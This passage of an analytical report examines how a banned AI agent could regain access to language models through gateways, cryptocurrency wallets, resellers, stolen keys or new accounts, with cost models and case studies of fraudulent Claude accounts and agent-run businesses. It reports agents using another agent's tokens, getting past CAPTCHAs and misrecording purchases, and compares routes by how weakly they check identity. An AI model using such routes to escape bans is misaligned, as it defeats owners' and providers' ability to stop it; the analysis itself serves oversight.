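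It is hard to tell how many agents buy model access this way. Alchemy, which sells blockchain services, counts more than 100 million x402 payments since the launch, but that total also includes payments for data and other online services. The standard has large backers. Coinbase handed it to the Linux Foundation in April 2026, and Stellar lists Google and Visa among the members of the foundation that promotes it. Cloudflare, another founder, has proposed a version in which the customer pays later (Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*). A seller that waits for payment has to trust the customer, so it would have a reason to ask for some form of identity again.

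The 402 exchange does not depend on anonymous money. In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) adapted it to a simulated version of UPI, India's instant bank payment system. They note that identity and compliance requirements dominate the design of such systems, and they left KYC checks out of their prototype. The Machine Payments Protocol can also carry card payments. With bank money, the seller no longer needs an account for each customer, but a bank still knows who paid. Only some forms of cryptocurrency remove both the need for a customer account and the bank's knowledge of the payer.

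### What an owner can limit

Owners who give an agent a wallet can at least decide how much to put in it. On 12 November 2026, Lightning Labs released pi402, a tool that lets a coding agent buy model use with bitcoin. Jones reports that a human still funds the wallet and that the tool has controls for the price of each request and the daily total.

Uddin and colleagues tested limits of this type. Their prototype refused any payment above $10 and any that would take the day's total above $100. Across tests that included deliberate overspending, the limits reduced total spending from $550 to $400. The prototype also blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a spent payment token and all 20 to use a forged one. The tests were small, and the prototype's designers chose the attacks and assumed that the agent could not alter the server or its records.

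A prepaid wallet would have protected Alice better than the Stripe session she forgot. If she had put $50 of bitcoin in a wallet for BobClaw, it could have spent only that $50. With the open Stripe session, it could spend up to $100 a month with each provider for as long as her card worked. The wallet would stop protecting her, or anyone else, if BobClaw found a way to add money to it.

### Gateways that register agents without a person

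Companies that sell these payment systems argue that ordinary sign-ups shut agents out. Lightning Labs correctly points out that agents have no government ID or bank account. Alchemy claims that they can't fill in sign-up forms, and according to the notes to Bewick's interview, they also can't complete CAPTCHAs or wait for a verification email. The claims about forms, CAPTCHAs and emails are out of date, because Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both opened accounts on ordinary sites and got past CAPTCHAs in 2026.

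An agent can easily get a wallet. Lightning Labs' *Announcing Wavelength* (2026) describes a bitcoin wallet that an agent can install and connect on its own after reading the instructions. But a new wallet is empty, so an agent with no other money must receive some before it can pay for anything.

The company ATXP, short for Agent Transaction Protocol, runs a gateway to models including Claude, GPT and Gemini, and its documentation addresses agents directly. An agent can register itself with one command, without a human login. It receives an email address, an Ethereum cryptocurrency wallet, a token that works like an API key, and $5 of credit. When the credit runs low, the agent can add cryptocurrency or send its owner a payment link.

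If ATXP's claims are accurate, it offers an account in the strict sense, because the agent uses nobody's identity and needs no money of its own to start. At $1 per million tokens, the free credit would pay for about one task of 100 steps, which is enough to get an agent running again but not to keep it running.

ATXP doesn't explain in its introduction what stops one agent from registering many times. A thousand registrations would cost the company $5,000 in free credit, so it has a reason to prevent them. It might limit sign-ups from one internet address or withhold the credit from suspicious accounts. No independent test has established how easily an unaided agent can register, so the evidence for ATXP is weaker than for PPQ, where the seller at least confirmed a purchase.

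The email address that comes with the account could be useful to an agent elsewhere, given how long Mythos 5 spent looking for one. But these addresses all end in the same ATXP domain, so a site that does not want agents as customers can block all of them with one rule.

OpenRouter entered this market earlier but has since become less convenient for agents. In December 2024, OpenRouter's *Crypto Payments API* (2024) introduced a way for software to buy model credit with cryptocurrency without opening a web page. OpenRouter invited developers to build one of the first agents that could "fund its own intelligence". The feature no longer works because Coinbase withdrew the service behind it. OpenRouter now directs customers to buy credit on its website, where Coinbase handles the cryptocurrency payment.

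A claim that circulated among developers in 2026, that OpenRouter was replacing accounts and API keys with x402, appears to be wrong, or at least premature. OpenRouter's guidance on cryptocurrency sends customers to an account's credits page, and the Stripe Projects command it introduced in April creates an account and issues an API key.

OpenRouter's change makes an agent's purchase slower but does not require an identity check. An agent that can use a browser might be able to complete the web page, as agents do with other forms, but it would first need to be logged in to an OpenRouter account. PPQ does not require an account.

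### The provider's customer is the gateway

OpenAI and Anthropic do not list cryptocurrency as a way to buy API credit. OpenAI asks for a standard credit or debit card, and Anthropic's payment pages mention only cards. A developer on OpenAI's forum (*What happens when AI agents need to pay OpenAI themselves?*) describes an agent that can earn and hold USDC but can't spend it on OpenAI's models. The developer has to move the money through a bank or card first, and calls this an unnecessary bottleneck. The same bottleneck is a safeguard against an agent acting without its owner, because the agent can't spend its USDC at OpenAI until a person converts it.

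A gateway removes that step. Suppose BobClaw pays a gateway in USDC for a reply from a Claude model. The gateway sends the request to Anthropic with its own API key and returns the reply to BobClaw. Anthropic charges the gateway, so Anthropic's billing records show the gateway's account but not BobClaw's wallet.

This is also the commercial appeal of a gateway. Orrick's *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026) describes OpenRouter as giving customers more than 400 models through one API, without having to renegotiate contracts. (Orrick is the law firm that represented OpenRouter in the sale, which Stripe announced on 19 August.)

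Anthropic can still examine the text of BobClaw's request, whoever pays for it, and refuse to answer. To stop BobClaw from sending more, Anthropic has to either ask the gateway to block BobClaw or close the gateway's account. If the gateway had 10,000 customers, closing its account would cut off 9,999 others. Anthropic would probably do that only if the gateway refused to help or had few legitimate customers.

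OpenAI and Anthropic both let business customers attach an end-user identifier to each request. If a gateway gives BobClaw the same identifier every time, the provider can recognise BobClaw's requests and block them without affecting anyone else. The identifier doesn't need to reveal a name, but it stays the same only as long as the gateway can recognise the customer. A gateway that identifies BobClaw by a wallet address would give it a new identifier when it returned with a new wallet.

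So a gateway might cooperate fully and still fail to keep an agent out. It could close BobClaw's account within minutes of a request from Anthropic, and BobClaw could open another a few minutes later. To make the ban last, the gateway would need its own identifier linking the new account to the banned customer, such as the Stripe account identifier that OpenRouter can receive for customers who arrive through Stripe Projects. PPQ and ATXP attract customers partly by not asking for such an identifier.

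When a US order barred foreign nationals from two Claude models in June 2026, Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. It would know even less about the users of a gateway that lets people pay in bitcoin without an account. Under a similar order, Anthropic could keep serving customers it had identified but would have to withhold the models from that gateway.

An agent's request can also pass through several gateways before it reaches a model. ATXP expects "nested" payments, in which agents start further agents that each buy their own tools and model use. If one gateway buys from another, a model provider that wants to block a customer has to rely on each company in the chain to pass the request on, and any one of them can stop it by not cooperating. When a gateway runs an open-weight model on its own machines, there is no separate model provider, so the gateway alone decides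 whom to serve. Only its hosting company, its payment partners or a court could put pressure on it.

### Resale terms and monitoring

Model providers have contracts with the gateways that buy from them. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from reselling its services without its approval, and OpenAI's terms forbid them from trading in API keys without its consent. In exchange for approval, a provider could, for example, require a gateway to send a stable identifier for every user, act on reports within a day, or verify the identity of anyone who pays in cryptocurrency.

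A gateway has a strong reason to accept such conditions. If Anthropic cut off a gateway that sells Claude, GPT and Gemini, customers who wanted all three would go elsewhere. The US chip controls that took effect in November 2026 already take a similar approach by requiring suppliers to ask about a foreign data centre's customers. But conditions do not deter companies that resell access without permission, because those companies have already broken the provider's terms and expect to lose accounts.

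Gateways can also look for abuse themselves. On 27 October 2026, OpenRouter published a post about screening for child sexual abuse material across its service, according to Plushcap's *OpenRouter Blog*, a list of the company's posts. Recognising a banned agent is a different task, but it also requires a gateway to inspect what its customers send.

Like a model provider, a gateway might recognise BobClaw by its persona and instructions even if it paid from a new wallet. This would partly make up for the missing anchor, but the gateway would have to store customers' requests, which conflicts with the privacy that attracts some people to bitcoin payments.

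A facilitator processes x402 payments for many sellers, so it could block an address for all of them at once. This would be quicker than asking each seller to block it, but sellers don't have to use a facilitator, and the agent could switch to another address.

### Freezing stablecoins and identifying their buyers

The issuer of a stablecoin can make an agent's money unusable. A program on a blockchain records USDC balances, and Circle, which issues USDC, can add an address to the program's blocklist. The program then blocks transfers into or out of that address, even though the owner still has the private key. In August 2022, after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins come from, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the sanctioned addresses. A US law passed in July 2025 requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze coins when lawfully ordered to.

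A freeze locks the whole balance at an address, so an agent can lose far more money to it than to a ban by a seller that charges per request. A freeze is also slower than a ban, because issuers normally act on court orders, sanctions or police requests, and breaking a model provider's terms is not in itself a crime. An agent using a million tokens a minute at $1 per million could spend $50 in under an hour. Freezing is therefore a much greater threat to an agent that has built up savings than to one that spends money as it arrives.

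Bitcoin has no issuer to hold an equivalent power. A company that holds bitcoin for its customers can still block a withdrawal, but the owner of a self-custodial wallet holds the keys and can pay without any company's permission. Alby once offered both kinds of wallet. According to *Self-Custody for You and Your AI*, it closed its custodial wallet, which handled more than a million transactions a month, in January 2025 because it did not want to seek the licences and introduce the KYC checks that the wallet required. Its customers could then run their own wallet software or leave.

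Most people get their first cryptocurrency by buying it at an exchange. In the United States, the European Union and many other places, the law requires exchanges to identify their customers much as banks do. The exchange records who bought the coins and which address it sent them to. If the buyer then passes them to an agent, an investigator can use those records and the public ledger to trace the agent's payment back to the buyer.

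A commenter on *ZK API Usage Credits*, a forum discussion of private payment for AI services, described this trail as a privacy problem. The design lets a customer deposit money, in one example 100 USDC, and then make paid requests that the provider can't connect with one another. The commenter praised the unconnected requests but pointed out that the deposit is public. Anyone who can link the address to a person through an exchange learns, even before the first request, that the person uses the service.

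The trail is of limited use to a provider trying to enforce a ban. An exchange won't normally disclose a customer's name to a gateway or a model company, so tracing a payment to a person usually requires the police or a court. The trail can help hold an owner responsible afterwards, but it does not prevent another purchase.

The trail also exists only if someone bought the coins. An agent paid in cryptocurrency for its work could spend it at a gateway without using an exchange, since it wouldn't need to convert the coins into ordinary money. Two agents are known to have tried to get cryptocurrency for themselves, and neither had succeeded. Klaud priced its data service in a stablecoin but had no subscribers, and Mythos 5 searched for coins to pay for a phone number and found none.

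## The 24,000 fraudulent Claude accounts

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they drew more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their replies) from Claude. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Like a banned agent, the people behind these accounts needed new ones to keep using Claude, but on a far larger scale.

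The companies could not have become legitimate customers, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic says they wanted Claude's replies for distillation, which means training one model on the output of a stronger one. AI companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but these three had no permission to distil Claude.

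### Three companies and their resellers

MiniMax generated most of the traffic, with over 13 million exchanges, mainly about coding and tool use. Anthropic noticed this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through hundreds of accounts. The accounts were of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges. In some prompts it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, and in others it asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors.

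Together, the three totals average about 700 exchanges per account across the 24,000 accounts. An agent that takes a hundred steps per task would send that many requests in seven tasks. But the accounts probably carried more traffic than this, because the companies shared them with other people.

Proxy resellers, which sell access to models without the provider's permission, shared the accounts among their customers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Resellers spread their accounts across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that offer Claude, so no single ban could shut a network down. Anthropic does not say how long after a ban a replacement account appeared.

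None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits, and that many commentators had little sympathy for a company that had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. In TechInformed, Erik Cambria, a professor of AI in Singapore, said the line between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry, and Austin Horng-En Wang of the research organisation RAND suggested that Anthropic might have been building a case against selling more chips to China.

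These are reasons to be careful about Anthropic's motives and about how wrong distillation is, but not to doubt that someone ran thousands of accounts and replaced the banned ones. It hardly matters which company did this when the question is whether a banned customer can return.

### How Anthropic linked the accounts

Account linking means working out that several accounts belong to one actor. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata (details sent with a request, other than the prompt) and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The table lists this evidence alongside what it might reveal about a single agent that returned after a ban.

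| Evidence | What it showed in February | What it might show about one returning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payment methods | DeepSeek's accounts shared them | The new account uses the banned account's card |
| Timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic | Little, since there is only one account to watch |
| Request metadata | Matched DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff | Possibly the owner, if the owner's details come with the requests |
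| Internet addresses and infrastructure | Helped to attribute all three campaigns | Both accounts run from the same place |
| Reports from other companies | Supported some of the attributions | Little, unless the agent had caused trouble elsewhere |

The shared payments and timing suggested that DeepSeek was dividing one stream of work among many accounts. Anthropic also compared the dates of MiniMax's activity with the company's public product plans.

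Most of this evidence links accounts that are active at the same time. If an agent opens a new account only after losing the last one, there is no group to detect, so the provider has to compare the new account with records of past accounts.

Anthropic has done that too. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an account created with a randomly generated email address shortly before it was used. The operator logged in through some of the same intermediary computers as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. In about an hour, one customer used Claude to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic linked the account to the banned group, but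 only after customers had made use of it.

### What companies tell one another

In February Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. An indicator is a trace that others can search for, such as a web domain or an internet address. In September it published several linked to a Chinese app studio that had used Claude to run thousands of fake dating profiles, and it alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio was using.

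Indicators help other companies recognise an operator's equipment, which can be replaced, but they do much less to identify the person. Anthropic has not described a shared list of banned customers, and a lone agent would rarely justify the kind of investigation that produces indicators.

A joint US government advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), goes further. It recommends that model providers, cloud platforms and gateways compare activity with one another, because each sees only part of a campaign that runs through all of them. The agencies list this among three actions to take immediately, which suggests that the companies were not yet doing it routinely. They also report that some gateways automatically obscure details about their users, which would leave less to compare.

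The same advisory proposes that, instead of banning an account it suspects of distillation, a provider could subtly alter the replies to make them less useful for training. Unlike a ban, this would not alert the customer to switch to another account. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of finding out. Altering replies may also be a poor way to deal with a runaway agent, since it could make the agent's behaviour less predictable without stopping it.

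### The sign-up paths Anthropic tightened

Anthropic responded to the February case by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which it called the paths that fraudsters exploited most often. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but these paths can come with benefits that ordinary customers have to pay for. *Free tokens for sale*, a summer 2026 analysis by Okta, which sells login and identity software, puts Anthropic's credits for startups at $25,000 to $100,000 each.

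An agent trying to stay online has less reason to pose as a startup, because it needs only a little credit to begin and an application would invite questions about a company that does not exist. The tightening therefore protects Anthropic against bulk fraud but does little to stop an agent that signs up as an ordinary paying customer.

Anthropic also built classifiers, programs that sort traffic by type, to detect distillation and coordinated accounts. By September it was trying to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time.

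### After the identity checks began

The bans did not keep the three companies out for long. Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies it had caught since February, including all three from the first case. The table gives figures for the five companies whose exchanges Anthropic counted.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
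| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax had set up its own proxy reseller behind a shell company. The reseller sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic believes it was meant to collect the conversations for training.

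A banned account can be replaced quickly if the alternative is set up beforehand, as Alibaba's case shows most clearly. When Anthropic banned its first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool that was already running. The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly describe operators whose software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. OpenClaw can do the same for an ordinary owner who has configured several keys.

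Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). The Next Web reported that the six companies the US agencies named (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, under its international name Z.AI) did not respond either. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

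Anthropic began asking some customers for an ID and a selfie in April 2026, so nearly all of the exchanges in the table took place after these checks began. They total about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total. In two weeks of July, DeepSeek alone accounted for about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

This comparison doesn't show whether the checks reduced fraud, because Anthropic may have become better at finding it and demand for Claude was growing. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how hard it is to open an account, because one account can send a few requests or thousands. Better measures would be how long an operator needs to replace a banned account or how many accounts fail verification, but Anthropic has published neither.

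Resale prices are some indirect evidence that identity checks didn't cause a serious shortage of Claude accounts. A shortage should have made resold access expensive, but in July, three months after the checks began, Okta found sellers offering discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions to AI services and described the market as thriving. The discounts don't prove that accounts were cheap to open, because they come partly from free credit, stolen accounts and sellers who secretly substitute a cheaper model.

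One reason may be that most accounts never face the check. According to the September report, Anthropic can demand verification when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. A reseller can use an account until Anthropic demands verification and then discard it. An agent that runs on a server in a supported country and has no customers of its own would show neither sign.

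In April, a US House committee found that Chinese users and companies had kept access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad after American AI companies tightened their controls, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A White House memo that month, quoted by Lawfare, referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation, but in less detail. TechInformed describes a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using third-party services to hide where its requests came from, and a Google case involving more than 100,000 prompts. Neither gives the number of accounts.

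Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CNBC that some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of accounts, according to Adevărul's Romanian report of the interview, *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. He thought it very hard to stop these organisations completely but worth slowing them down.

### Why a single agent is a different case

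The 2026 campaigns show that phone codes, cards and bans did not stop the companies and their resellers from replacing accounts at scale. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent could do the same, because these groups had resources that an agent acting alone would lack. They had staff to solve problems and money to keep thousands of accounts in reserve. They could also use real people's identities or buy false ones, while an agent with one owner has only that owner's phone and face. Anthropic says the resellers used stolen cards as well.

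On the other hand, an agent needs far fewer anchors. The 20,000-account network had to keep finding new ones, while an agent might need one new set after each ban. Okta, which sells passkey technology, recommends that providers make new customers register a passkey, a login credential stored on a device, because fraudsters can't produce passkeys in bulk. It concedes that a passkey would not stop a determined person from opening an account. An agent that wanted a single account and had a suitable device would be closer to that person than to a bot farm.

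The companies were also much easier to notice than a single agent would be, because their combined traffic was so large and repetitive. Anthropic describes variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The individual accounts were not unusually busy. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, while an agent that sent one request a minute would send 1,440 a day.

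Adevărul mentions two warning signs. One is an account that sends thousands of requests instead of a few dozen, and the other is a large number of new accounts that appear at once. A busy agent would show the first sign but not the second. The many legitimate customers who run agents also show the first. The NSA, CISA and FBI add new accounts that immediately use as much as their limits allow. A returning agent that resumed its full workload on the first day would fit that description, and so would a business that moved a finished product to a new account.

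A single agent could therefore be harder to find than a campaign thousands of times its size. The provider would have to link the new account to the banned one through something they share, such as the card, the server or the text of the agent's instructions. That requires searching old records, which the provider would do only if it thought one agent was worth the effort.

### Stolen keys and resold access

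An agent can also use someone else's API key instead of opening its own account. Anthropic's September report describes hackers linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment for it, who stole several AI keys while breaking into companies. They then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

When someone uses a stolen key, the phone number, card and any identity document on the account belong to the victim. The provider therefore has none of the thief's details to refuse next time, and banning the account would punish the wrong customer. The provider or the victim can cancel the key in moments once one of them notices the problem. Okta's remedy is to replace permanent keys with credentials that expire after a short time, so a stolen one soon becomes useless.

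Agents have already used credentials that were not theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used another agent's GitHub tokens, and a model API key would be no harder to use.

Resold access is the other way to avoid opening an account. Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising it on underground forums and messaging platforms, and considers these a fraction of the market. Two accidentally exposed their user numbers. Each had fewer than 1,000 users, and one counted 872 of its 881 as active. Chinese-language services appear to be more numerous and much larger. Resellers take cryptocurrency, and many ask for no personal information.

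For an agent, buying from such a reseller is much like buying from an authorised gateway that does not ask who its customers are, except that the reseller also replaces banned accounts. An agent that could not open even a second account could pay a few dollars to a reseller that already had 20,000.

The service is unreliable, however. A provider can close the reseller's accounts in the middle of a task, and the reseller can read every prompt or deliver a weaker model than it advertised. Some sellers also make false promises. One offered Okta's researchers an account with an AI video service for $40 in cryptocurrency and said a paid membership would follow the free trial. The seller supplied a username and password, but the membership was fake. A forum for trading stolen data had banned this seller, who had a history of cheating customers.

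## What a replacement account would cost by each route

An agent that lost its account could regain access in five ways, including buying it from a reseller. The table compares them. The table's price for a phone code is the Cambridge researchers' general market figure.

| Route | Money | Delay | Scarcity | Risk of linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct account | About $1 for a phone code, plus lost credit (smallest purchase $5) | Minutes at OpenAI, unknown at Anthropic | Three accounts per phone number, and as many cards as banks will issue | High if the card, number or server is the same |
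| Direct account with an ID check | The same, plus whatever another person charges | Minutes, once someone agrees to help | One OpenAI account per person | High, because name, birth date and face stay the same |
| Account in a person's name, through Stripe | Nothing to open | One command | Needs a new Stripe customer after a ban | High at a provider that keeps the Stripe identifier, low elsewhere |
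| Gateway paid in cryptocurrency | Unspent credit | Minutes | Unlimited wallets | Low, but higher if the coins move on a public blockchain |
| Resold access | A few dollars, if the seller is honest | Depends on the seller | As many accounts as resellers can keep open | Low for the agent, high for the reseller |

The routes differ little in cost. A direct account costs about $6 if the agent loses $5 of credit at the next ban, and the other routes start at nothing or a few dollars. Resold access may cost more than its list price because some sellers may not deliver. If half of all sellers took $5 and delivered nothing, a working purchase would cost $10 on average.

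The routes differ much more in scarcity and linking, ranging from one OpenAI account per person to an unlimited supply of wallets. The agent would probably take whichever route had the weakest checks and still led to a good enough model. If Anthropic required a passport from every direct customer, an agent could still reach Claude through a gateway that required no identification, so the check would do little until Anthropic made its gateways require passports too.

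### A simple model of the overhead

Let c be the cost of one replacement account, including the credit lost with the old one, T the number of days the new account lasts, and r the agent's daily spending on the model. Over the life of one account, the agent spends rT on the model and c on the account, so replacing accounts adds a fraction c/(rT) to its model bill.

For example, suppose a replacement account costs $10 (c) and the agent uses $20 of model time a day (r). If each account lasts five days, the agent pays $10 for every $100 of model use, an overhead of 10%. If each lasts one day, the overhead is 50%. The table also covers other lifetimes and a heavier user that spends $143 a day, the 2026 average for an AI-run shop in San Francisco.

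| Lifetime of each account | Overhead at $20 a day | Overhead at $143 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 5 days | 10% | 1.4% |
| 1 day | 50% | 7% |
| 1 hour | 1,200% | 168% |

Doubling the cost of an account has the same effect on the overhead as halving its lifetime, but shortening the lifetime is more practical for a provider. Suppose accounts last 30 days and the provider wants to raise the lighter agent's overhead from 1.7% to 50%. It could find the agent in one day, or it could make each replacement cost $300. Every honest new customer would then have to pay that $300, including someone who wanted to try the API with $5. Detecting agents faster by acting on weaker evidence would close more honest accounts, but most customers would never notice the change.

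A scarce anchor limits how long the agent can continue rather than how much it pays. If the agent can use five people's identities, each good for one account, and each account lasts five days, it has at most 25 days, whatever its budget. With $1,000 and a total cost of $22 a day, it could afford about 45 days, but it would run out of identities on day 25 with $450 unspent. Faster detection helps here too. If the provider found each account in one day, the same five identities would last only five days.

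Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit more generally in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, which studies agents that could pay for their own operation without a human sponsor. An agent that earns enough money still has a "choke point" if it depends on one host or on an account tied to an identity, because shutting that down stops the agent. To persist, a group of agents must start new copies faster than defenders remove old ones. For a single agent with one account at a time, that means opening a new account at least every T days, which it can't do once it has used its last identity.

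The limit of 25 days holds only if every route to a suitable model requires an identity, so a single gateway that accepts a new wallet would remove it.

### Where the model fails

The cost model treats an account's lifetime as fixed, although the agent's behaviour affects it. A provider may notice heavy use sooner than light use. If it caught the agent after every $50 of model use, the overhead would be 20% at any pace. Working more slowly would then keep the agent online longer but would not let it do more work per account.

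The provider can compare each replacement with a growing number of banned accounts, so later replacements may be caught sooner. If the first replacement lasts five days and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, the total approaches ten days but never exceeds it, however many accounts the agent buys. An agent might avoid this by changing its card, server and instructions each time, but each change would add to c.

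The model also assumes that every attempt to open an account succeeds. If the agent succeeds nine times out of ten and cannot retry after a failure, it will use ten accounts on average, including the first, and last 50 days at five days per account. If it succeeds half the time, it will average two accounts and ten days. A spare account would protect the agent against one failure, but the agent would have to pay for it in advance and keep the provider from linking it to the main account.

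The formula doesn't account for working time the agent loses before a new account becomes useful. If Anthropic kept the account on low limits for four of the five days it lasted, the agent would still pay $10 but get only one day of full activity.

Finally, replacing the account daily adds only 7% to a bill of $143 a day, but the agent must still be able to afford the bill itself. If it cannot raise $143, it will stop before the account checks matter.

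### What a capable agent spends in a day

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The hundred-step task described earlier sends about 5 million tokens, so its input alone would cost $40 at the full rate. But most of that input is repeated history, which costs $0.20 per million tokens if it is still in Anthropic's cache, a temporary store. The repeated text would then cost about $1, and the new text and output a few dollars more.

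The agent has to keep working to get that discount, because the cache lasts only five minutes by default for customers who use an API key. If the agent waits longer, it pays the full rate for its whole history at the next step. Notebookcheck reports that OpenClaw can use hundreds of dollars of tokens a day, and describes a user's account of spending $380 in a day that included a routine check every 30 minutes. With checks that far apart, a five-minute cache would expire before each one.

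Supervised agents cost much less. Anthropic says companies that use its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and 90% of users stay below $30. Those developers start and stop the agent during a working day, so an agent that ran all night could easily cost more. The $20 in the example is therefore towards the low end for a strong model.

Qu and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $1 an hour, or $24 a day, to run MiniMax M2.5, one of the cheaper models, under certain settings. They also expect cost to depend heavily on how often an agent fails and has to repeat its work.

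### Whether agents earn more than they spend

Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding only if its expected revenue at least equals its operating cost, which they divide into model use, other tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent whose accounts are banned must also pay for replacements, which add c/T a day, the cost of an account divided by the number of days it lasts. In the illustrative case, the agent would have to earn $22 a day if accounts lasted five days and $30 if they lasted one, not counting the cost of a server or of anything it sold.

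The evidence from 2025 that agents could earn money was poor. Qu and colleagues report a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects such as 3D animation and architectural design. They also cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or 10 cents a post. That is more than $22 a day, but they don't give the agent's running costs, and one good week does not show that it could keep earning.

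Agents have since become much better at the work. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic. An agent that completes two projects in five could plausibly earn its $22 if clients hired it, though clients would want refunds for the rest. It would also need an account on a freelance site, which Klaud, the agent with no revenue, believed it couldn't open.

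Business experiments test more of the problem, because the agent has to find customers and control its spending. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent for the job.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models and better tools largely eliminated loss-making weeks in the second phase. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request. But people still stocked the shelves and rescued the agent from bad deals, and it had to ask a human before making purchases. Anthropic does not say whether it subtracted the cost of the model when calculating profits.

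*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run the vending business much better than an AI agent. He also said that agents do best in simple operations. In a trial with about 25 Fortune journalists, another of his agents lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. An agent that kept its own accounts this badly might not notice that its credit was running out.

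A shop open to the public did much worse. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) reports that a San Francisco shop run by Claude models took in $17,194 from 4 March to 22 June and used $15,744 of tokens, the source of the $143 a day above. Tokens therefore cost 92% of revenue, which left $1,450 for stock, wages and rent over 110 days. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. About half of that was rent, at $7,500 a month. An agent selling online would not have to pay that rent, but it would still have to pay for tokens.

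Petersson also described AI-run radio stations that spent money almost as soon as they received it, often on new songs. A banned agent with the same habit would have nothing saved for its next account.

In the most recent test, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (December 2026), Andon Labs had three leading models each invent and run five online businesses with no shopfront. All 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business started with $1,000 and received a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, and that the models had no human help.

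| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses exclude the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. Claude Fable 5.2 made about $44 a day in sales per business, enough to cover a $22 running cost, but it spent roughly $2.45, mostly on advertising, for every dollar it took in. Three days is a short time for a new business, and advertising may pay off better once an agent learns what sells. So the test is stronger evidence that agents lose money at first than that they will keep losing it.

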